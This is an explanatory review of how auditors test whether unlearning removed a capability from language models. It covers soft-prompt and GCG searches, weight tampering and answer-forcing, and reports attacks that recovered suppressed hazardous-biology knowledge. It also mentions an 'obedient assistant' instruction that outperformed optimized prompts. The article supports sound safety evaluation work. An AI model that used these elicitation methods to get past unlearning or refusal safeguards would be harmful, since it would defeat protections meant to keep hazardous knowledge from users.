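# Searching a model's inputs to check whether an unlearned capability is gone

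## What it means for a capability to be gone

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some knowledge or capability, usually without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law and copyright disputes created much of the demand for it, and researchers have since proposed using it to remove hazardous knowledge from models before release. An auditor can check whether the removal worked by searching the model's inputs, which means trying many prompts, or letting an optimization program construct them, and looking for any that bring the capability back.

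In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The original model answered 70% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. After unlearning with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), it answered 24% correctly, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. An auditor could not tell from that score alone whether the knowledge was absent or hidden. In this case it was hidden, because the best of six attacks on the model's internals brought the score back to 71%.

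A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers, and passes the embeddings through layers of arithmetic whose settings are called weights. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Training adjusts the weights, and fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of text. Unlearning methods usually work with a forget set, the data whose effect the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, the data whose effect should stay.

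Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, illustrate where knowledge is stored. Overwriting the embedding of "Harry" with that of a generic name such as "Jon" would do very little to make a model forget Harry Potter, because a user could swap the two names in the prompt and swap them back in the reply. Unlearning has to remove the link between Harry Potter and magic, and that link is in the weights.

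### Absent, suppressed, damaged

A chance-level score fits three conditions. The capability may be absent, so that the model behaves like one that never trained on the data. It may be suppressed, meaning it is still there but does not show. Or the model may be so broadly damaged that it fails the biology questions along with much else. Multiple-choice tests are especially bad at telling these conditions apart because, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out, the same result can come from qualitatively different behavior.

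Damage is the easiest of the three to spot. Che and colleagues also tried gradient difference, one of the oldest unlearning methods, and got a model that scored 25% on the biology questions, as good a result as ELM's. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, dropped from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.3, while the ELM model still scored 7.6.

The conditions can overlap. Tampering raised the gradient-difference model's score back to 67%, so the model was damaged but had kept its biology knowledge. A model trained with another method, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), scored only 36% after the worst attack, but this is weak evidence of absence because the model also scored just 1.2 on MT-Bench. A model that can barely write a sentence will fail to show knowledge whether it has any or not, and Che and colleagues give TAR little credit for its resistance. Damage also comes in degrees.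 *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), which tests the unlearning of narratives, places the saved versions of its models along a frontier between suppression and collapse. The usable part of that frontier varies with the method, the narrative and the language.

The boundary between absent and suppressed is harder to draw, partly because researchers define the terms differently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which the knowledge has weakened inside the model but is still there. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can. The best of five attacks through the ELM model's inputs raised its score only to 38%, so by this definition most of its biology knowledge was erased, but the tampering result indicates that all of it remained. This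 looser definition may be enough for a model that users can reach only through a chat window, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

### The reference model

Any model will learn biology if it is fine-tuned on enough of it, so an auditor who recovers the capability by fine-tuning can't conclude much until they run the same fine-tuning on a reference model, one trained without the forget set. Che and colleagues kept their runs to 16 steps and at most 128 examples, which makes fresh learning an unlikely explanation, but whether those limits are strict enough depends on how much the reference model learns from the same runs.

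*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with retraining. Let D be the training data and F the forget set within it. Because training involves chance, retraining on D without F yields a distribution of possible models, R. Unlearning yields a distribution U. Exact unlearning requires U = R. Approximate unlearning requires dist(U, R) ≤ τ, where τ is a tolerance and dist is a stated measure of distance that may compare either weights or behavior.

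Under this definition, a model can score too low. The reference model sometimes guesses correctly, and it may even have learned the "forgotten" fact from another document that nobody asked to remove. A model that refuses every question on the subject therefore scores below the reference instead of matching it. The definition can also require more than refusal. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on somebody else's mathematical reasoning without permission. If that training made the model better at mathematics in general, the influence of that reasoning remains even if the model refuses to repeat the solutions.

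Reference models are nevertheless rare. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), and avoiding that cost is the main reason for unlearning. Outsiders also have no access to the true training data of deployed models, as *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, so they could not retrain without part of it even if they had the money. And for a capability such as "hazardous biology", there may be no definite F to leave out. Yoon and colleagues would therefore stop calling such work unlearning, though the wider usage is well established.

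They suggest stand-ins for a model that never learned the material: a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the forget set, a smaller model retrained without that set, or, if the model learned the material in fine-tuning, a repeat of the fine-tuning without it. The effort seems worthwhile, because Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built small models with known contents and found that it was hardly possible to tell from answers alone whether the facts had been suppressed in a model or never learned.

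### The usual test beds

Much of the evidence on unlearning in language models comes from three test beds from 2023 and 2024. The oldest is the Who's Harry Potter model. Eldan and Russinovich listed about 1,500 names and expressions from the books, with generic substitutes ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"). They then fine-tuned the model on the original text, using the model's own predictions on the altered text as labels. Fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for training Llama 2. They judged the result by "Familiarity", a score that GPT-4 gave to the model's completions.

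The model's Familiarity score was 77% below the original's, which suggested that the unlearning had worked. But when Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model on trivia questions in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, it did about as well as the original, and slightly better on short answers. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations could also predict the answers to easy questions as accurately as before unlearning. Lynch and colleagues suspect that Familiarity overstated the method's success, because the score rises when a model uses vocabulary from the books, which the fine-tuning had trained this model to avoid. They also found that unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of English mythology.

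*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem of the missing reference by using made-up facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuned models on them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because no other source mentions these people, fine-tuning a model on only the remaining authors produces a proper reference model with little compute. For each question, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality". A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, and a value below 0.05 means it detects one.

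None of the four methods tested reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Some methods reached it with larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable, and some began to produce gibberish after two passes over the data.

WMDP, the source of the biology questions above, deals with real hazards. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are proxies that cover knowledge next to or leading up to the dangerous material, and Li and colleagues removed anything sensitive. Their own unlearning method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, but it also removed a good deal of introductory virology, which they had hoped to keep. WMDP has no reference model, so unlearned models are compared with chance performance instead. This is a weaker standard, as the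 gradient-difference model shows.

### Where the edit was made

How an auditor should proceed depends on which part of the system the developer changed. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a chain of three parts: a component that prepares the input, the network with its weights, and the decoding rule. Unlearning can alter any of them.

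In prompt-based unlearning, the developer adds an instruction or some examples to the input to steer the model away from the subject. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes replies in which a Llama 2 model denies having heard of Hagrid and magical creatures. Decoding-based unlearning changes the final step, when the model chooses each output token. The ULD method trains a helper model to retain the forget set's content and subtracts a multiple of the helper's output scores from the main model's at that step.

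In both cases the original weights are intact. An auditor with access to them can remove the added prompt or the subtraction, ask the question again and get the old answer without any search. This option is not available to an auditor who can only use the finished service. Behavioral tests can miss that the weights are intact. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for ULD on the smallest TOFU task. By TOFU's own statistic, the system was almost indistinguishable from a model never trained on the forgotten authors, even though the system's weights still contained every fact about them.

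Only weight-based unlearning calls for a search, because there is no wrapper to take off. Hu and colleagues file Who's Harry Potter under decoding, since its recipe combines the outputs of two models. Eldan and Russinovich used the combination to produce training labels, however, and then changed the weights, so it belongs here. The main weight-based methods are these:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the correct answers become less likely.
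- Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set to limit the damage.
- Gradient ascent with a KL term instead penalizes predictions on the retain set that drift from the original model's.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) modifies gradient ascent so that the model deteriorates far more slowly.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random direction.
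- Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions from the forget set.
- Replacement training, as in Who's Harry Potter, teaches it a generic answer.
- Task arithmetic derives a set of weight changes from a helper model and subtracts them.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by intention. Gradient ascent and related methods are meant to remove a capability, while RMU and refusal training are meant only to suppress it. They add that many of the removal methods may in practice work like suppression. For example, Hu and colleagues taught a model the postcodes of invented people and then applied gradient ascent with a KL term. The model typically produced nonsense when asked for a postcode directly. But gradient ascent pushes the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so Hu and colleagues could recover up to 97% of the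 postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step.

### Hits and misses

A successful search is stronger evidence than a failed one, because one valid hit is enough to show that something remains. A hit is valid only if the answer comes from the model, so prompts that contain the answer and scores that luck could explain don't count. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a very simple search, which put questions in Russian to a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. When asked who Severus Snape was, the model replied that he taught magic, which was not in the question. Its answer about Dumbledore is weaker evidence, because the question already identified him as part of the Harry Potter series and the reply added only the name of the books' author.

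An input that recovers the capability can also show what the unlearning suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gave unlearned models the opening words of answers to TOFU-style questions, without the key fact, and the models completed the answers correctly about 90% of the time. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing of the answers rather than the facts.

Failing to find a capability in a search doesn't prove that it is gone. Suppose an auditor tests a set S of inputs from the set X of all possible inputs. The best score on S may be lower than the best score on X, but it can't be higher. Che and colleagues make the same point about harm, noting that the worst behavior an evaluation finds is a lower bound on the worst the model can do. More searching can raise this bound but can't turn it into an upper bound unless S covers all of X, which is impractical because there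 are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

A failed search can easily lead to too strong a conclusion, as Li and colleagues' early evidence for their method, a forerunner of RMU, shows. They ran GCG, a program that adjusts a prompt token by token to draw out a chosen answer, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. Classifiers trained on the activations did hardly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that the knowledge could not be recovered by these means. A year later, Che and colleagues applied a wider set of attacks to a Llama model unlearned with RMU. Its biology score rose from 26% to 34% with attacks on the inputs alone, and to 57% with tampering with the model. Every input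 attack in that comparison had to produce a prompt made of real tokens, but an auditor with access to the embeddings can drop that restriction.

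## Soft-prompt search in language models

A soft prompt is a short sequence of input vectors that gradient descent adjusts directly. Unlike the token embeddings in an ordinary prompt, these vectors need not match any word. An auditor needs access to the model's weights to use a soft prompt. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) applied the method to unlearned models, to their knowledge for the first time. Several later audits use variants of their procedure.

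### The algorithm

The auditor freezes the weights, so that nothing inside the model changes during the search. They convert a question into embeddings, append n extra vectors, and choose a target text that the model should produce next. At first the model gives the target a low probability. The gradient shows, for every number in the extra vectors, whether raising it would make the target more or less likely, and the program moves each number a small step in the helpful direction. One step is:

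Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − α · sign(∇L(F(E ‖ Pₜ), y))

- E holds the embeddings of the question, one row per token.
- Pₜ is the soft prompt after t steps. It has n rows and D columns, where D is the length of one embedding (4,096 in Llama-2-7B).
- ‖ joins the two, with the soft prompt after the question.
- F is the frozen model, which turns the joined input into probabilities for the tokens that follow.
- y is the target text.
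- L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each target token, averaged over the target.
- ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the soft prompt.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, as +1 or −1.
- α is the step size, which Schwinn and colleagues set to 0.001.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number moves by the same 0.001 however steep the gradient is. Schwinn and colleagues tried five update rules and found this one the most stable. They started from the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks, though the starting point made little difference. They didn't change the question's own embeddings because doing so risked garbling the text.

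The search ran for 100 steps. After each step, the model received the question, the current soft prompt and the target, and generated 100 more tokens. The auditor reads this continuation. The target only serves to put the model in a state where it might answer.

### What to optimize for

If an auditor trains a separate soft prompt for each question with the correct answer as the target, a correct output is not evidence that the model still knows the answer, because a soft prompt can make a model output almost any text. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), a single vector was enough to produce 150 random characters. Schwinn and colleagues used neutral openings as targets instead. For TOFU, the target was always "Sure, the answer is". For Harry Potter, GPT-4 wrote an affirmative opening for each question that did not give the answer away.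 The gradient then carries no information about the answer, so a correct continuation has to come from the model's remaining knowledge or from chance.

The other choice is between individual and universal prompts. An individual search fits a new P to each question. A universal search fits one P to N questions at once, by minimizing their average loss:

(1/N) · Σᵢ L(F(Eᵢ ‖ P), yᵢ)

The auditor can then try the same P on questions that were not used in the search, which makes it safer to use correct answers as targets. Che and colleagues ran their search on 64 biology questions that they kept out of the final test. They adjusted the embeddings of a fixed introductory sentence, within a limit on the size of the change. They argued that success with a universal prompt reflects elicitation, since one prompt cannot force a different answer to every new question. However, the prompt can still encode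 general test-taking tricks that raise scores on multiple-choice tests.

### Reading the middle layers

A language model normally converts only its last layer's vectors into token probabilities. Schwinn and colleagues applied the conversion to every layer, in case the answer was present in the middle layers but disappeared near the end. At each step they read one token from each layer, then fed the last layer's token back in as the next input. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a single run produces the normal output and 31 others from earlier layers. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) uses a related technique, the tuned lens, which does the conversion with a separate linear model.

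On Harry Potter, the best universal search answered 14 of 55 questions from the last layer alone and 17 from all layers. The first 16 layers contributed nothing, and the last layer produced more correct answers than any other. Some of the gain from reading all layers may be luck, because 32 texts are more likely than one to contain a given name.

### Harry Potter and TOFU

To test the Who's Harry Potter model, Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, and a program searched the model's outputs for keywords. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom. With a soft prompt, it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Other recoveries were messier. When asked about the three-headed dog, the model produced several emojis and a digression about the second and third books before "Fluffy", which would still count as correct under a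 keyword check.

| Model and test | Tries per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked directly | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best universal soft prompt | 100 | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt on unseen questions | 100 | 28.6% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompts and sampling combined | both | 38.2% |

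The result on unseen questions comes from a search that used a quarter of the questions and left the rest for testing. With the soft prompt from that search, the model answered 12 of the 42 test questions. When the questions were split in half, the best result was lower, at 5 of 28. Schwinn and colleagues take this as a sign that searching on fewer questions works better. They may be right, but the counts are too small to show it. The soft prompt had still picked up something that worked on the subject in general.

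Using more vectors generally lowered the score. Universal prompts scored 30.9% with either one or five vectors and 25.5% with 20. Individual prompts scored 25.5%, 21.8% and 20% with one, five and 20 vectors respectively. Twenty vectors did not beat one in any version of the Harry Potter test. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The search is only rewarded for making the opening likely, and 20 vectors give it 81,920 numbers to adjust. It can make the opening likely in ways unrelated to answering a question, which makes the text after the opening worse. A universal prompt has to work for many questions, which rules out some of these solutions and may be why universal prompts beat individual ones here.

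The number of vectors hardly mattered on TOFU. Schwinn and colleagues trained models to forget two of the fictional authors and scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Without a soft prompt, the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.28 and the one unlearned with gradient difference 0.26. With soft prompts, the scores were between 0.49 and 0.54, and between 0.46 and 0.52 on unseen questions. These figures are harder to interpret than the Harry Potter ones. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong, and the score comes from the best of many attempts. Schwinn and colleagues also do not report a score for the same search on TOFU's reference model.

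### Correct at least once

Schwinn and colleagues named their main measure the cumulative success rate. For n questions it is

CU = (1/n) · Σᵢ δᵢ

where δᵢ is 1 if the correct answer to question i appears in at least one of m outputs, and 0 otherwise. They chose it because a model that has to keep a secret should keep it on every attempt. That is a sensible standard for a leak, but the measure also rewards guessing. If a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ on each independent try, the expected contribution of that question is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. A guess that succeeds 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 63%.

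In their sampling results, individual samples were correct 3.6% of the time on average, exactly what the unlearned model scored when asked once, so the whole rise to 27.8% came from asking each question 100 times. If every question had had the same 3.6% chance on each try, the model would have answered about 97% of them correctly at least once in 100 tries, so the correct answers must have been concentrated in a minority of the questions. They also chose the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, by its score on these same questions. At the ordinary setting of 1, the result was 23.6%.

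Among searches that triggered the opening, soft prompts were correct in 9.7% of tries, 2.7 times the rate for sampling. This comparison better reflects what the optimization added than the gap between 30.9% and 27.8% does.

The comparison with the original model is uneven because the original got only one try per question. Schwinn and colleagues describe 30.9% as close to the original's 34.5%, and the combined search scored higher than the original. An unlearned model is unlikely to contain more knowledge of Harry Potter than the model it came from, so the extra tries must account for some of the search's score.

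In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 35 questions to the original model and the unlearned Who's Harry Potter model, sampling 50 answers per question from each model. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it contained. The average answer scored 0.865 for the original and 0.434 for the unlearned model, while the best of 50 scored 1.000 and 0.944. So the original also improves with more tries, and counting only the best answer hides most of the difference between the models. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the two models differed, so their numbers can't simply replace the missing baseline in the earlier experiment.

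A model that never saw the material would improve as well. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from MUSE-News, a test bed built from news articles. The question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the article produced a string of codes when it always chose the most likely token, but at least one of 64 random samples contained the correct number, 669. The new number is close to the old one, which makes it a natural guess.

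Reisizadeh and colleagues also provide a way to compare models at the same number of tries. Draw n samples for a question and count the c correct ones. The chance that a random choice of k samples includes at least one correct answer is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers in 200 samples, for example, the estimate is 1% for one try and 44% for 50 tries. An auditor can plot this for the original, the unlearned and the reference model and look at the distance between the curves. The formula assumes independent samples. It does not carry over directly to the steps of a soft-prompt search, since each step starts where the previous one stopped. There, the simplest fair comparison is to run the entire search on all three models.

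In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then searched, at five depths from layer 0 upward, for universal perturbations of the prompt's internal vectors that made the models answer 32 questions correctly. To their surprise, the perturbations worked on other multiple-choice questions. But the same method failed when the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

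O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations taught the models general strategies for multiple-choice tests. One such strategy, always choosing the longest answer, scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The models' scores rose even though the researchers had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A universal prompt that raises a multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge until the auditor has tried it on a model like these.

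### Real tokens

Searching over real tokens is harder. GCG, the program that Li and colleagues ran for seven hours without success, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps that should lower the loss, then runs the model on the shortlist to find the ones that do. It has to test them because swapping a token changes its embedding too much for the gradient to predict the effect reliably. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the soft search took 600 forward passes (running the model) and 600 backward passes (computing gradients), while GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, GCG needed roughly 3 to 14 times as much computation as the soft search.

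*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) runs GCG on only the five questions with the shortest answers, to save compute.

Restricting the search to real tokens also limits what it can achieve. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) isolates this effect on a harmless task, getting a model to reply in German. When the search targeted the same internal state but used 20 soft vectors instead of 20 real tokens, it succeeded on 97% of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 93% with Qwen3-1.7B, well above the rates with real tokens. With a stronger version of the target, Qwen's success rate dropped to 70% because many of its outputs were empty.

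Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on unlearned models, using "Sure, the answer is" as the target for both. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini after unlearning facts about real people, several Llama 2 models after unlearning TOFU authors, and the Who's Harry Potter model. The soft search scored higher in 32 of 34 cases.

An auditor can type a prompt made of real tokens into a chat window, and can even develop it on a different model first. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GCG suffixes recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the model's parameters. A soft prompt can't be used this way because it consists of vectors in the model's embedding space, and rounding each vector to the nearest token does not help. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) examines soft prompts trained to improve mathematical reasoning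 in six models. Between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other, even though in five of the models they had moved far from it. Rounding would therefore mostly return the text that the search started from.

A successful soft prompt is therefore most relevant to models whose weights people can download, though it may also be evidence about other models. Among Che and colleagues' 65 unlearned models, those vulnerable to embedding search tended to be vulnerable to attacks made of real text too. An auditor could run embedding search first, since it takes less compute, and use the results to decide which models to search with real text. Typed prompts can also force answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that a long string of optimized tokens may itself carry information about the forget set.

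### Newer models

By late 2026 researchers had run soft-prompt search on newer model families, though not always to test unlearning. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included it in a toolkit they ran on Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models, but they measured whether models refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' audit is the most informative on unlearning, and it is less favorable to soft prompts than the 2024 Harry Potter result.

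Although the soft search nearly always beat GCG, it beat simply asking the question in only 11 of the 34 cases. One reason is that many of the models had forgotten little. All twelve unlearned Phi-3 models scored higher than the original, which left nothing to recover. But soft prompts also raised the score in only 8 of the 17 cases where unlearning had lowered it. In this comparison, Chen and colleagues scored one answer per question, generated by always taking the most likely token, whereas Schwinn and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer at any of 100 steps. A search that disrupts most answers and rescues a few will therefore score poorly on Chen and colleagues' measure but well on Schwinn and colleagues'.

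Soft prompts helped most with models that had learned to refuse. After refusal training on 30 people, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.456 when asked directly and 0.664 with a soft prompt, compared with 0.794 before unlearning. This makes sense, because an affirmative opening is the opposite of "I don't know". A written instruction to play an obedient assistant scored higher, at 0.805. The written instruction also scored highest on the Who's Harry Potter model, which scored 0.568 when asked directly, 0.560 with GCG, 0.713 with a soft prompt and 0.779 with the instruction. Such instructions need no optimization, so an auditor has good reason to try a few before starting a search.

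## When the search supplies the answer itself

An optimized prompt might contain facts about Harry Potter, whereas an instruction to play an obedient assistant does not. An auditor who optimizes for the correct answer can get it from a model that never knew it. This is answer-forcing, the clearest case of information injection, in which the audit puts the missing knowledge into the prompt or the weights. According to two 2025 papers, one on soft prompts and one on prompts made of real tokens, injection weakens much of the evidence that unlearning fails.

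### Forcing an answer out of any model

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Haokun Chen, Szyller and colleagues (not the team behind the Llama-3 and Phi-3 audit) counted how many vectors they had to append to a question before the model produced the correct answer. They reasoned that successful unlearning should raise this count. Each attempt targeted the answer itself and ran for up to 3,000 steps. After a failure, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. They tested seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, on the TOFU task of forgetting 20 of the 200 fictional authors.

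They also ran the search on models that had never trained on TOFU. Llama-2 came out before TOFU existed, so it can't have known anything about these authors. The average number of vectors was about three in every case:

| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, lowest and highest of seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

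No two models differed significantly. The lowest p-value, 0.509, came from comparing Llama-2 before and after refusal training. When the researchers allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The Harry Potter results were similar. The unlearned model needed between 4.1 and 6.5 vectors on average, depending on the prompt format, and an ordinary Llama-3 needed 5.6.

The significance test would usually have missed a real difference of one vector between two models, because the counts varied so much. Their standard deviations were about as large as their averages, and the reported figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.7 vectors for the difference. This kind of audit has a problem regardless of the test. A model with no knowledge of the authors gave the right answers after a short search, so getting right answers this way is not evidence that a model knows them.

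To see how much text the search could force, Haokun Chen and colleagues dropped the question and used strings of random characters as targets, which no model could have memorized or guessed. One vector could make the model produce 150 characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400. Some runs stalled and had to be restarted, but never more than ten times for one string. Each character was one of 94 and so carried log₂ 94 ≈ 6.6 bits, which means the single vector supplied nearly 1,000 bits. They stopped at ten vectors and 400 characters for lack of computing power, so these figures are not upper limits.

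Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the capacity of a vector more directly. They trained one vector at a time to make a frozen model reproduce a passage, and Llama-3.1-8B managed up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of them correct. They used old books, which the models had probably seen in training, and fan fiction published after October 2024, which they had not. The limit was 1,568 tokens for both. For random words it was 792. They also computed the information gain:

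C = H(text) − H(text given the vector)

H is the model's total surprise at the passage, in bits, so C is how much of that surprise the vector removes. On average, C was about 4,900 bits for the books, 4,800 for the fan fiction and 4,500 for the random words, so a vector supplies roughly the same amount of information whatever the text. The passages of ordinary prose could be longer than the random ones only because the model can predict some of the English without the vector. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the model has seen a text by checking whether a vector can produce it.

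### What the result leaves standing

The result rules out any audit that trains a prompt toward the correct answer and then counts that answer as a hit. The paper's title makes a broader claim. The first version of the paper called soft-prompt attacks "an inadequate tool". The version published in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language technology, says they "can be" one. It also limits the finding to "a strong auditor setting" and concludes that auditors must use the attacks carefully. By then, Ren and colleagues had repeated the broader claim in their survey, which describes soft-prompt attacks as an extreme case of prompt tuning.

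Haokun Chen and colleagues tried to fix the forced-answer audit by training a classifier to tell vectors optimized on a model without TOFU from vectors optimized on a model with it. The classifier fitted its training examples but could not decisively sort vectors from the unlearned models. This may be a general difficulty. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) points out that *Cramming 1568 Tokens* found that vectors trained for the same text from different starting points often end up far apart.

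Schwinn and colleagues' searches mostly escape this criticism because their targets were neutral openings. The problem of many tries remains, but a comparison with the original model can expose it. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues used targets that pushed for an affirmative reply without revealing the answer. They got 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original Llama-2 model and 50% from the unlearned one. Because they ran the same search on both models, the small gap is fair evidence that most of the knowledge survived.

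Universal prompts also remain a valid test, as long as the auditor scores them only on new questions, as Che and colleagues did. The answers to their 64 training questions amount to at most 128 bits, and a single vector can hold many times that, so a high score on those questions would not show that the model still has the capability.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, builds this requirement into a measure called conditional distance. It is the smallest number of vectors that brings a model's performance on a whole task up to a chosen standard:

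C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

M is the model, D is the distribution of task examples, T is the standard, and L is the loss with n vectors. Nordby calculates the final losses on examples that the search never saw. Haokun Chen and colleagues also count vectors, but they train the vectors for one question at a time, so their count measures how hard it is to force the model to produce a particular text.

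Nordby tests soft prompts on next-token prediction. Language models already train intensively on this task, so a soft prompt should not make them much better at it, and prompts of up to 64 vectors didn't. The loss of a 410-million-parameter model on its own training corpus was 2.64 without a soft prompt and 2.66 with 64 vectors. The models were small, the searches were short, and none of the searches involved unlearning, but the results show that a search over a broad task doesn't automatically find an improvement.

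There is also some evidence that forcing a model to recite a passage does not give it knowledge it can use elsewhere. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) added target tokens one at a time so that the model reproduced the passage perfectly, and one vector held about 1,438 tokens on average in Llama-3.1-8B. When they placed these vectors in front of ordinary test questions, multiple-choice accuracy fell moderately, even with the original text also in the prompt, and performance on tests that required the model to write collapsed almost entirely. A vector trained on many questions might behave differently, since its training rewards whatever the questions have in common.

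### How much a typed prompt can carry

Prompts made of real tokens hold much less information than soft prompts, but they can be long. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) modified GCG to search for one prefix that would work on all of WMDP's biology questions. They tuned the prefix on six questions that the original Zephyr-7B had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. On the full set of 1,273 questions, it raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9% and the NPO model's from 29.5% to 46.0%. The original model scored 64.4%.

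In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues suggest that such a prefix might contain the answers. The prefix had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and they compare its capacity with the size of the answers:

- Capacity of the prefix: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.
- Correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

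The answers just fit. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the prefix reactivated the knowledge or introduced it.

The second figure is too high, because it charges two full bits for every correct answer although a guesser gets a quarter of them for free. For four equally likely options, the least information per question that allows an accuracy of p is

R(p) = 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) · log₂ 3

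where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). The formula gives 0 bits at 25% accuracy and 2 bits at 100%, as it should. At 55% it gives about 0.29 bits per question, or some 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The prefix had about four times the room it needed, so on capacity the argument is stronger than Feng and colleagues make it.

But capacity only shows what a prefix could hold if someone with all the answers wrote it. Łucki and colleagues' search used six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Any information it put into the prefix about the other 1,267 answers could have come from the unlearned model, in which case the knowledge was still there and the audit was right. It could also have come from patterns that the questions share, such as correct options being longer than wrong ones.

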